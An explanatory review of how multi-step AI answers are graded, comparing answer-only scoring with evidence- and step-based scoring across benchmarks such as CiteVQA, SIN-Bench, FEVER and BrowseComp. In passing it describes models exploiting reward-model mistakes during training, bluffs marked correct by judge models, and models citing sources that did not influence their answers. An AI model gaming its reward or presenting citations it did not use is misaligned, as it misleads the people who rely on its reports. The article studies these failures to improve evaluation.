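# Scoring the evidence as well as the answer: how multi-step AI reasoning is graded, and what checking cited support can show

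## What can be graded besides the final answer

Researchers usually test an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and count how many it gets right. When a question takes several steps, some researchers also grade the sources the system cites, the reasoning it writes out, or both. They do this because a system can reach a right answer by guessing, by recalling something from its training, or by relying on a source that does not support it. The systems are mostly language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and they often have a search tool or a set of documents to draw on.

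### The parts of an answer

Suppose the question is which of two mines had the higher injury rate last year. Mine A's annual report lists 12 injuries among 400 workers, and Mine B's lists 10 among 250. The rates are 3% and 4%, so the answer is Mine B. Working this out takes four figures from two reports, and comparing only the injury counts gives the wrong answer. But with only two possible answers, a guess is right half the time.

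The final answer is the short result that a grader can compare with a reference answer, in this case "Mine B". The evidence chain is the ordered series of source material and intermediate claims that the system presents as leading to that answer. For the mines, the chain has seven links: two figures for Mine A, the 3% calculated from them, two figures for Mine B, the 4% calculated from them, and the comparison of the two percentages.

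An anchor is a checkable pointer to one piece of evidence, such as "Mine A's report, page 14, staffing table". Some benchmarks require more precise anchors than others. In *SIN-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read scientific papers, the chain alternates between figures, each with its own identifier, and pieces of text. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the document, the page and the coordinates of a box around the exact paragraph, table or image.

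Reference evidence is whatever the benchmark's makers have marked as needed for the answer. Ma and colleagues decide what is needed by masking one piece of evidence at a time and giving the rest to a strong model. If the model no longer reaches the right answer, the masked piece counts as crucial. All four mine figures should count as crucial, since the calculation fails if any one is missing. But the question has only two possible answers, so the model could still guess "Mine B" with a figure missing, and the procedure would then fail to mark that figure as crucial.

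A source supports a claim if, read in context, it gives a reader sufficient grounds for the claim. Entailment is the strict form of support, in which the claim must be true if the source is. The four figures together entail that Mine B had the higher rate. Mine B's report alone supports "4%" but doesn't show that this rate was the higher one.

Checking all this by hand is slow, so both benchmarks use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, for part of the work. A judge model can recognise that "the second mine, at 4%" and "Mine B" are the same answer, which a text match would miss. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that judge models occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct.

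Answer-only grading scores only the final answer. Process-based grading scores the evidence or the reasoning steps, with or without the answer. People who train models make a similar distinction. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training on final results with training on each step of school arithmetic problems. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, how many solutions with a right final answer contained a wrong step. They kept the two counts separate because an answer key is enough to filter out bad reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, but not bad reasoning that ends in a right one.

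School exam boards also differ on whether a correct answer can earn full marks without working. In A-level mathematics, Pearson (2024) allows accuracy marks only to candidates who have earned the relevant method marks, although a right answer to a very short question may imply the method. A rule that withholds credit for one part of a response until another part passes is a gate. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024) for a further mathematics certificate gives full marks for a correct answer without working unless the mark scheme rules it out, as it does for proofs. One sample script contains only the number −29 and earns all three marks.

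### What a guess is worth

Suppose a system faces 100 questions with two possible answers, like the one about the mines. It can work out 60 of them and guesses the other 40. About 20 of the guesses are right, so the system scores about 80%. About a quarter of its right answers, 20 out of 80, are guesses, and a reader can't tell from the score which ones.

If a system can work out a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *C* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*C*. For the mines, that is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. With four options, the score would drop to 0.7, and one right answer in seven would be a guess. Guessing raises the score even less on open questions, such as what Mine B's injury rate was, because a blind guess is almost never right.

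Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, guessing is also the best policy. A guess about the mines earns half a point on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities a system assigns to the possible answers. This is still true when the system has a search tool but the search doesn't turn up a confident answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading.

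Educational testers have had a correction for guessing for a long time. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the usual formula:

corrected score = *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1)

*R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options. The system above has 80 right and 20 wrong, so it scores 80 − 20/1 = 60, which is the number of questions it could work out.

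The formula estimates how many answers were lucky but doesn't identify which ones. Frary also points out that when nobody leaves a question blank, the corrected scores are only a rescaling of the raw ones. With 100 two-way questions, for example, the corrected score is twice the number right minus 100, so the systems rank in the same order as before and an exceptionally lucky one keeps its advantage.

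The arithmetic also rests on the crude assumption that a system either knows the answer or guesses at random. *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (Lord, 1974) calls this assumption "usually totally implausible" for people. Partial information can make a correct guess more or less likely. A system that finds the injury counts but misses the workforce figures will tend to pick Mine A and do worse than chance. One that finds only the workforce figures might correctly pick Mine B, but only by assuming that small mines are dangerous.

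*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reproduces lucky guesses in a controlled experiment. The researchers gave language models prompts with a value missing. They completed each prompt in two hidden ways, so that the same unsupported answer would be right in one version and wrong in the other. Of 64 responses, 21 gave an answer that the visible evidence did not support, and 11 of those were right by chance. In total, 54 of the 64 responses were right, about a fifth of them by luck. The near-even split between right and wrong guesses results from the design, so it does not show how often guesses succeed elsewhere.

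The researchers added a control program that checked only whether the visible evidence supported the answer and had no information about whether the answer was right. In those 21 cases, it requested the missing evidence. All ten wrong answers became right, and the 11 answers that had been right without support stayed right and now had support.

### Four combinations

An answer can be right or wrong, and the evidence offered for it may or may not support it. The mine question can illustrate all four combinations.

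| | Evidence supports the answer | Evidence does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The system cites all four figures, computes 3% and 4%, and answers "Mine B". Answer-only grading gives full credit. | The system guesses "Mine B" and cites a page about safety training. Answer-only grading gives full credit. |
| **Wrong answer** | Mine A's report has a misprint, 21 injuries instead of 12. The system computes 5.25% and answers "Mine A". Answer-only grading gives no credit. | The system compares 12 injuries with 10, ignores the workforce figures, and answers "Mine A". Answer-only grading gives no credit. |

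The misprint case illustrates a general point about citations that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*: a wrong answer can correctly cite a document that contains false information. Anyone repairing the system needs to know which kind of wrong answer it gave, because the misprint calls for a better source, while the comparison of raw counts calls for better reasoning.

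Most advocates of evidence scoring worry about right answers that lack support, and Ma and colleagues found many of them. Three of the models they tested scored about the same on answers alone, with GPT-5.4 at 87.1 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus at 85.9. When a response needed both a right answer and an adequate citation, they scored 59.0, 76.0 and 17.5, respectively. The two scores are not quite comparable, since the answer score averages graded marks and the joint score counts responses that pass, but that difference does not explain Qwen3.6-Plus's fall from 85.9 to 17.5. A bad citation does not prove that a model guessed, because it may have read the right table and cited the wrong one.

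Results are more mixed in studies of written-out reasoning. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, 66 of 996 right answers (about 7%) had reasoning that scored very low. *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over a supplied text, looks at flawed solutions instead. Of the solutions with at least one faulty step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had filled a gap with background knowledge that happened to be correct, and sometimes it had noticed the problem and corrected it.

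The number of right answers with bad reasoning depends on whether one counts errors that the system later corrects. A system that first writes 12/400 = 30% and then corrects it to 3% has made an error, but its answer still has support. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 solutions and found 24 that combined a right answer with a reasoning error, but only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. One of those two involved a choice between up and down in a question about a muted violin, a gamble much like the one in the mines example. Right answers with bad reasoning were therefore fairly common in that sample if any error counts, but rare if only a missing argument does.

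### Truth, support and influence

Three questions about an answer are easy to confuse. Is it true? Does the cited source support it? Did the source influence it?

Whether a source supports a claim depends only on the source and the claim, not on whether the claim is true of the world, which a benchmark approximates with a reference answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing support by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree that the claim holds "according to" the source. The test deliberately leaves out whether the source is correct. The listener may have to combine facts from the source with background knowledge. For example, if a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, the listener must add them and know that these are the three *Lord of the Rings* films to conclude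 that the trilogy runs 558 minutes. The paper lists this among its hard cases. The mine question is similar but requires division instead of addition.

Influence is whether the stated sources or reasons actually affected the answer. This property is called faithfulness, though some researchers confusingly use the same word for support. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model may well have learned "Berlin" in training, and then cite a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation supports the answer whether or not the model used the document to produce it, and the output looks the same either way.

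Cited reports can support an answer without having influenced it. A model whose training data included a news story about Mine B could answer from that story and attach the two annual reports afterwards. The answer would be true and the reports would support it. Nobody would notice that the model hadn't used them until a later pair of reports reversed the ranking and the model still answered "Mine B". A passage can also influence an answer it doesn't support. For example, a passage about a new safety programme at Mine A might lead a model to choose Mine B, although it contains no injury rate.

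In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that measures the three separately. They ran a small language model on 7,405 questions, most of which require facts from more than one document. Its answers matched the reference 53.5% of the time, while its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the reference evidence. So the model often cited the right documents but gave an answer the grader marked wrong, in some cases perhaps only because the wording differed. Agreement with the reference evidence is also only a proxy for whether the citations support the answer. A system can cite all four mine figures, divide them incorrectly and answer "Mine A", which those figures do not support.

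To measure influence, Faizan and Alharthi remove one document at a time, rerun the model and check whether the answer or citations change. This takes about 11 runs per question, so they left it out of the full test and reported worked examples. In one example, a cited source had little influence, while seven uncited sources shifted the output. The result for those seven deserves some caution, because the threshold for calling a document influential is set so that roughly half of all documents pass. Still, the example shows that the documents a model cites can differ from those that influence its output.

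Researchers disagree about which of these things a score should cover, and their proposals fall into four positions:

- Grade the answer alone, since the answer is what people use and a grader can check it cheaply against a reference.
- Refuse credit without evidence, so that "Mine B" earns nothing until the system also points to the figures behind it.
- Grade every step, so that a bad division costs something even when the last line is right.
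- Test whether the system used the support it states, by removing or altering a source and checking whether the answer changes.

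## The case for grading only the final answer

Someone who asks which mine had the higher injury rate wants the name of a mine. Two graders will almost never disagree about whether "Mine B" is right. Grading the evidence too takes more work, and the grader can get any of the extra judgements wrong.

Answer-only grading also treats all routes to a correct answer alike. Suppose a safety regulator publishes a table of injury rates. A system that finds the table can answer the question properly without opening either annual report, but a grader with a checklist of the four original figures would mark its evidence as missing. The same problem affects tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searches. *DynSTEER* (2026) argues that most of these tests penalise legitimate alternatives because they compare the agent's actions with a single reference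 path. *Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, therefore accepts a correct outcome whatever route the agent took.

Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises developers of coding agents not to enforce a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because the model may take an unexpected path that is entirely correct. It still suggests having a judge model assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely".

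### Training on answers and training on steps

Much of the argument comes from training experiments, where the choice of score affects what a model learns. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran such experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In the most outcome-based version, a model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and then trained on the solutions that ended in the right number. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

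At test time each model again wrote 96 solutions. The researchers picked one either by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns from labels for the final answer, and a process reward model learns from people's labels for the steps.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
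|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supporters of answer-only grading can cite the third column, where training on final answers did nearly as well as training on full solutions, with labels of one to four tokens (word fragments) per question instead of hundreds. Opponents can cite the faults counted in the last column, such as a solution in which the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks. The figures in that column are rough because the two raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average of their results; both found a fault in 7.9% of the solutions, and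 at least one did in 31.7%.

The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer itself. When they used this reward model instead of the answer key to train the outcome-based model, its rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. This method improved the reasoning without human step labels, but it relied on a grader that read the steps. The researchers warned that the result might not carry over to other subjects, since in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

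The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, R1-Zero, received rewards for correct results and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but not for the content of that reasoning. The developers suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones.

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the training method compared each response's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

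advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 responses are right and all have the correct format, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A lucky guess gets the same +1.7 as a careful derivation. Even so, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, the developers added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

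DeepSeek's developers had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the developers must keep retraining the reward model. They found process reward models good at ranking finished responses but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training, and they added that their failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

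*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models work better outside mathematics when trained on step labels or on outcome labels. The models picked the best of several solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and health. Some scored solutions directly, and others wrote a critique first. On mathematics problems, where people had labelled the steps, the direct scorers did better with step labels than with outcome labels. Across the 14 fields that advantage disappeared, and critique-writing models trained on outcome labels did best.

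One likely cause is noise in the step labels, which a language model produced for the 14-field data. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the human labels in the mathematics data, the direct step scorer was highly sensitive to the errors. Grading mistakes also accumulate over long solutions, because rejecting a single step can mean rejecting the whole solution. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, it will reject about 18% of sound ten-step solutions and 64% of sound 50-step ones. Models trained on step labels did particularly badly on solutions that went wrong and then recovered.

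Lee and colleagues judged every reward model by whether it identified correct final answers. By that standard, rejecting a correct answer because of a faulty step is a mistake, though a teacher might call it good marking. Their outcome-trained models also used the reasoning, since they got much worse when the researchers swapped in intermediate steps from other solutions. The results support training a grader on answer labels rather than noisy step labels, but they don't show that a grader should look only at the answer.

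### Questions that are hard to guess

If nobody can plausibly guess the answer to a question, a right answer is good evidence that the system got it from somewhere. BrowseComp, a benchmark that Jason Wei and colleagues released in 2025, relies on this. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how people wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions by starting from a known fact and adding conditions until nothing else fitted. In the mine example, the question might be which mine had 250 workers, ten injuries and a new winding tower last year. The writers ran up to five simple searches to check that they didn't reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. Existing models, including ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, also had to fail, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025).

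Such questions are much easier to check than to solve. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured the difference for one model, GLM-4.5, which made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. The gap depends on the question having only one right answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a system that can produce the unique answer can also check a proposed one by comparing the two. A system that can only check might have to try an enormous number of candidates to find the right one. If many answers are right, producing one of them can be easier than checking an arbitrary one.

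Open questions like these rule out blind guessing, but models can still answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without search tools, giving them four attempts at each BrowseComp question. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, was right at least once on 44.5% of the questions. When models had a search tool, they often used it to check a hunch. More than half of their queries built on ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved.

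A defender of answer-only grading can reply that a remembered answer is still right, and that a benchmark meant to test searching just needs newer questions. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 of them, each based on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so the new questions weren't simply harder. Graders still check only the answer, but somebody has to keep writing new questions because later models will have trained on the facts in the old ones.

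Answer keys have errors too. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents, including supporting documents that people have verified. *FineVerify* (2026) audited 200 of these questions by checking the evidence for each condition in a question separately, and confirmed that ten were faulty. Some had several right answers, and others had conditions that the official answer didn't meet.

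The design also limits which questions a benchmark can include. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) points out that if the task is to list everything that meets some condition, the people writing the answer key face the same difficulty as the AI. DeepSeek's developers found that comparing responses with a reference answer worked well for answers of a phrase or a sentence but poorly for long or open-ended writing.

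### Step scores and right answers

If good steps and right answers usually go together, grading the steps may add little. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) offers some support for this. It uses 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems that combine text with diagrams. Its step score measures how closely a solution matches one written by experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's step score averaged 42.9 out of 100 when its final answer was right and 35.3 otherwise. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the averages were 81.4 and 64.7.

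The pattern doesn't hold between models. Bagel, an image-generating model, got 4.8% of the text answers right but averaged 47.4 for its steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38.3% right and averaged 38.1. The expert solutions include visual steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can't produce images, scored zero on all of them. It lost credit for pictures it hadn't needed to reach the answer. Answer-only grading avoids this kind of bias towards one route. The benchmark also gives credit for alternative solutions where it has them, but only 72 of the 283 problems come with more than one solution.

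*ClawTrack* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.466 between step scores and success across 13,641 attempts at agent tasks. A correlation of that size leaves room for many exceptions. Suppose 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones each receive a pass or a fail for their steps. If 73 of the right answers pass and 27 of the wrong ones do, the correlation is 0.46, and 27 right answers still have failing steps. A passing step score also doesn't show that a particular answer is supported, since it may reward tidy planning or resemblance to an expert's solution. An answer with a low step score, in turn, may be well supported. One *ClawTrack* agent got a perfect result but a step score of only 0.38, because it spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before stumbling on the answer. It may have had good evidence by the end.

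A step score can also correlate with quality without giving an evaluator any new information. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked what such a score adds for someone who already knows the visible result and the cost. Their agents wrote software tests to detect a known bug. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes once a programmer has fixed it. The agents could see only whether their test failed on the faulty code, while the researchers used a hidden fix to check whether it also passed on the corrected code. Of 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, only 208 passed on the corrected code.

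Yan and colleagues measured how often a prediction ranked a good test above a bad one. Predictions based only on the visible result and cost did so about 83% of the time. Adding step scores from four smaller judge models did not clearly improve this figure, while adding scores from the largest, with 32 billion parameters, raised it by about five percentage points. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read, could provide most of that gain without step scores. This is good evidence that a step score may be redundant, at least for this kind of task. But the gain from step scores was largest, at 11 points, for the weakest agent, whose visible results were the least reliable indicator of whether its tests were good.

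### Acting on a single answer

The main objection to answer-only grading is that users don't have the answer key, but a system's accuracy score can still tell them enough to act. Suppose a safety inspector asks about the two mines to decide which to visit first. The system scored 80% on similar questions, so its answer, "Mine B", has roughly an 80% chance of being right. If acting on a right answer brings a benefit *b* and acting on a wrong one does harm *c*, acting is worthwhile on average when 0.8*b* is greater than 0.2*c*, or when the harm is less than four times the benefit. An inspector who makes hundreds of such decisions may reasonably care about little besides the average outcome.

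But the inspector can't tell from the score whether this particular answer was a guess, and the score applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 beat DeepSeek v3.2 60.4% to 51.4%. On *LiveBrowseComp*, which tests recent facts, it lost 28.0% to 37.6%, so someone who used BrowseComp scores to choose a system for researching recent events would have picked the worse one.

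A system can make fewer errors by declining to answer when it is unsure. Uesato and colleagues let one of their process-trained models skip the 30% of problems where its chosen solution had the lowest reward-model score, and its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Such filtering cut errors about fivefold for models trained on human-written solutions, whether the reward model had learned from outcomes or from steps, and about threefold for the model trained on final answers. Answer-only grading can test whether such a confidence score works, although the score here came from a model that had read the reasoning.

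The inspector could also check the answer. For a BrowseComp question, this means checking whether the proposed answer meets each condition, but for the two mines it means redoing the whole calculation. A system that cites its sources would save much of that work. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues considered final-answer error a fairly complete measure when a user or a program can quickly validate the result, but thought that people would struggle to rely on even a correct answer to a factual question without seeing its sources.

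In some jobs, the user also needs the system to follow the right procedure. *CXBench* (2026) tests customer-service agents on tasks such as disputing a bank transaction. Its outcome check passes any agent that files the correct dispute, even if it never gave the customer the required disclosures, so the benchmark has a separate process grade to catch the omission.

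## Refusing credit to an answer without evidence

A safety inspector who has to act on the answer "Mine B" could ask the system to point to the figures behind it. Some benchmarks give a right answer little or no credit unless the response also identifies evidence that supports it. This removes most of the reward for guessing. If credit also depends on citing all four figures, a system gains nothing by guessing before it has found them, and once it has, it can do the division instead.

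Such a rule also favours systems whose answers the inspector can check by opening two reports at the cited pages. Benchmarks differ in how much evidence they require, and in whether missing evidence cancels the credit for an answer or only reduces it.

### Correct, unsupported or wrong

The practice of refusing credit to answers without evidence is older than today's language models. In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology added a question-answering track to TREC, its series of text-retrieval evaluations. Systems had to return a document with each answer, and human assessors judged each response correct, unsupported or wrong. "Unsupported" meant that the answer was right but the document didn't back it up. Strict scoring counted unsupported responses as wrong, and lenient scoring as right.

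The difference between the lenient and strict scores is the credit a system received for answers without support. For example, if a system works out 60 of 100 two-way questions, guesses right on another 20, and cites irrelevant documents for its guesses, its lenient score is 80 and its strict score is 60.

TREC relied on people to read the documents. Fact-checking researchers later automated the test by listing acceptable evidence in advance. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. A system must label each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For the first two labels, it must also return the Wikipedia sentences that justify its choice.

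One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Verifying it takes a sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that says this county is the most populous. Together they form a complete evidence set, and some claims have several alternative sets. The FEVER score for a claim is:

- 1 if the label is right and the returned sentences include at least one complete evidence set, or if the claim's correct label is "not enough info" and the system chose it
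- 0 otherwise

A system that labels the riots claim correctly but returns only one of the two sentences therefore scores zero. Like this one, about 17% of the claims need a combination of sentences.

Thorne and colleagues' baseline system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but its FEVER score was 31.87%. The difference means that for 19% of the claims, the system chose the right label without finding a complete set of listed evidence. Some of those labels were probably lucky guesses, since a random choice among three labels is right a third of the time. In other cases, the system found good evidence that the annotators had missed.

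It is hard to require evidence for "not enough info", because no sentence in Wikipedia shows that Wikipedia lacks the information. But exempting that label creates a loophole. The test set contains equal numbers of the three labels, so a system that always answers "not enough info" scores 33.33% without reading anything. That score would have beaten nine of the 24 entries in the competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). One entry found only 0.01% of the required evidence, so nearly all of its 30.20% score must have come from claims with the exempt label, yet it finished ahead of eight others. Scoring the supported and refuted claims separately would expose such a system, because it earns almost nothing on them.

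The FEVER score also ignores surplus evidence. In the competition, the team Papelo had the most selective system, with 92% of the sentences it returned appearing in the reference evidence. It came fourth, having found a complete set of evidence for only 50% of the claims that needed one. University College London's system came second. It found complete sets for 83% of those claims, though only 22% of the sentences it returned were in the reference evidence. The winning system labelled 68.21% of claims correctly and scored 64.21%, so by then good systems were losing only a few points to missing evidence.

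### A slogan and an average

*SIN-Bench* has the slogan "No Evidence, No Score", but its scoring is softer than that. In its question-answering task, a model returns an answer with an evidence chain, which pairs each figure with a piece of text that explains what the figure contributes. The benchmark computes four metrics, all between 0 and 1:

- Matching covers the cited figures that also appear in the reference chain. A judge model rates how well the text for each one agrees with the reference text, from 0 to 3. The metric is the average rating divided by 3.
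- Relevance counts a pair as correct if its figure is in the reference chain and its text earned at least 2 out of 3. Precision *P* is the share of the model's pairs that are correct, and recall *R* is the number of correct pairs divided by the number in the reference chain. The metric combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), known as F1, which is low if either is low.
- Logic compares the order of the matched figures with their order in the reference chain, using a statistic called Kendall's tau.
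- Answer accuracy is a judge model's rating of the final answer, again from 0 to 3 and divided by 3.

For *K* matched figures, of which *d* pairs are in the wrong order, the logic metric works out as follows:

tau = 1 − 2*d*/(*K*(*K* − 1)/2)

logic = (tau + 1)/2 = 1 − *d*/(*K*(*K* − 1)/2)

This metric is the share of pairs of cited figures that are in the right order. If a model cites the right three figures but swaps the last two, one of the three pairs is wrong and the metric is 0.67. The metric's name is broader than what it measures, since two figures can be in the right order in a bad argument.

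When none of the cited figures is in the reference chain, all three evidence metrics are zero. But the overall score for the task is the average of the four metrics, so a right answer with no evidence still earns (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. *SIN-Bench* acknowledges this in an appendix and explains that the aim is to stop answers alone from earning a high score. The smallest model in the test, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored 0.252 overall, about what a system would get if it answered every question perfectly and cited nothing.

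A wrong answer lowers the average less than missing evidence does. A response with perfect evidence and a wrong answer still earns 0.75. That may suit a researcher who wants help finding the relevant figures and will draw their own conclusions, but it would not suit the mine inspector.

GPT-5 had the highest answer accuracy of the eight models, at 0.767, but its evidence scores of 0.406 for matching, 0.336 for relevance and 0.578 for logic brought its overall score down to 0.522. Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate, at 0.726, but had a higher overall score, 0.567, because it did better on matching (0.521) and relevance (0.454). The logic metric barely distinguishes the models, ranging from 0.510 to 0.578, while relevance ranges from 0.164 to 0.454. For these two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the published overall scores equal the plain average of the four metrics. For the other five, they are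 lower than the average by up to 0.06, and the paper doesn't explain why.

*SIN-Bench* interprets GPT-5's results as a sign that the model answers from what it learned in training instead of from the paper it was given. That is possible, but a model that read the right figure and then cited the one next to it would get the same scores.

One small experiment suggests that asking for evidence may also improve the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's answer accuracy was 0.694 when it only had to answer and 0.726 when it also had to produce an evidence chain. The gain is equivalent to about five fully correct answers out of 158 questions, and the researchers ran each evaluation only once, so it could easily be noise.

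### Passing two tests at once

Ma and colleagues use a real gate in *CiteVQA*. A judge model grades the answer from 0 to 5, and separately grades how well the cited regions support it, also from 0 to 5. A program calculates recall, the share of the crucial pieces of evidence that the model has marked with a box. A box counts as a match if the area it shares with the reference box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. A response earns credit only if

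answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

Everything else scores zero. The judge's relevance grade is a second way to pass, meant to credit good citations outside the crucial evidence.

Ma and colleagues identify crucial evidence by masking one piece at a time, so they can miss facts that a document states twice. If Mine A's report gives the number of injuries in both a table and a paragraph, masking either one leaves the other, so neither counts as crucial. Ma and colleagues drop any question for which no piece counts as crucial. They also drop questions that a model could answer without seeing the documents, which makes it less likely that a right answer came from memory.

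GPT-5.4 had the best answer grades of the 20 models, with an average of 87.1, and its joint pass rate was 59.0%. The 28-point difference doesn't measure how many of its responses were right answers with bad citations, because the first figure is an average grade and the second is a pass rate. If every answer earned 4 out of 5, for instance, the average would be 80 even though every answer had passed.

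The published figures limit the possible share of responses that combined an adequate answer with an inadequate citation. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 87.1 out of 100, or 4.36 out of 5. Assuming whole-number grades, failing answers earned at most 3 and passing ones at most 5, so at least 68% of the answers must have passed, and possibly all of them did. Since 59% of responses passed the joint test, between 9% and 41% had an adequate answer but an inadequate citation. The range is 0% to 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% to 83% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Unsupported right answers were therefore certainly common for Qwen3.6-Plus, but may have been rare for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

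Ma and colleagues also sorted the failed responses by cause. Depending on the model, 35% to 52% of failures had an adequate answer but cited the wrong page or the wrong item on the page. Only 1% to 5% found the right item but drew the box badly, and the rest had wrong answers. They conclude that the models mostly cite the wrong evidence and that poor drawing is a minor problem.

One of the paper's own examples casts some doubt on this. The question asks for the hourly rates of a technical lead and a programmer if a contract runs for all five optional years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly and named the right table, "Contract Optional Years", in its text. But its box marked a different pricing table, so the response scored zero. A reader could have found the evidence from the text, although the box would have led them to the wrong prices. GPT-5.4 also found the right pages much more often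 than the right items. It cited 83% of the pages that held crucial evidence but matched only 31% of the crucial items.

The quality of the page images also affects the scores. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels, the joint pass rate of Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 22.5% to 11.8%, while its average answer grade fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. In the main test, the Gemini models received the original PDF files and most of the open models received shrunken screenshots, which may explain some of the difference in their scores.

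### Quotes instead of coordinates

If models can locate the evidence but can't express its position as coordinates, letting them identify it another way should raise their scores. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this with six open models on 719 of the *CiteVQA* questions. In one condition the models gave coordinates, as before, and in the other they quoted their evidence word for word. A program divided every page into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables, and a search model matched each quote to the most similar block.

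With quotes instead of coordinates, the share of adequate answers that failed the evidence test fell from 82–97% to 39–65%, depending on the model. The original *CiteVQA* scores can't provide these conditional shares. Answer grades stayed within 2.3 points for five of the six models, so better answers alone don't explain the drop.

But the quote condition also gives the models outside help, since another program now locates the quotes in the document. Liu and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effect of this help from the effect of quoting. In one, they moved each coordinate box to the block it overlapped most. In others, they dropped the quotes and searched the document with the question alone, or with the question and the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of crucial evidence found each way.

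| Model | Coordinates | Coordinates moved to a block | Search with the question | Search with the question and answer | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
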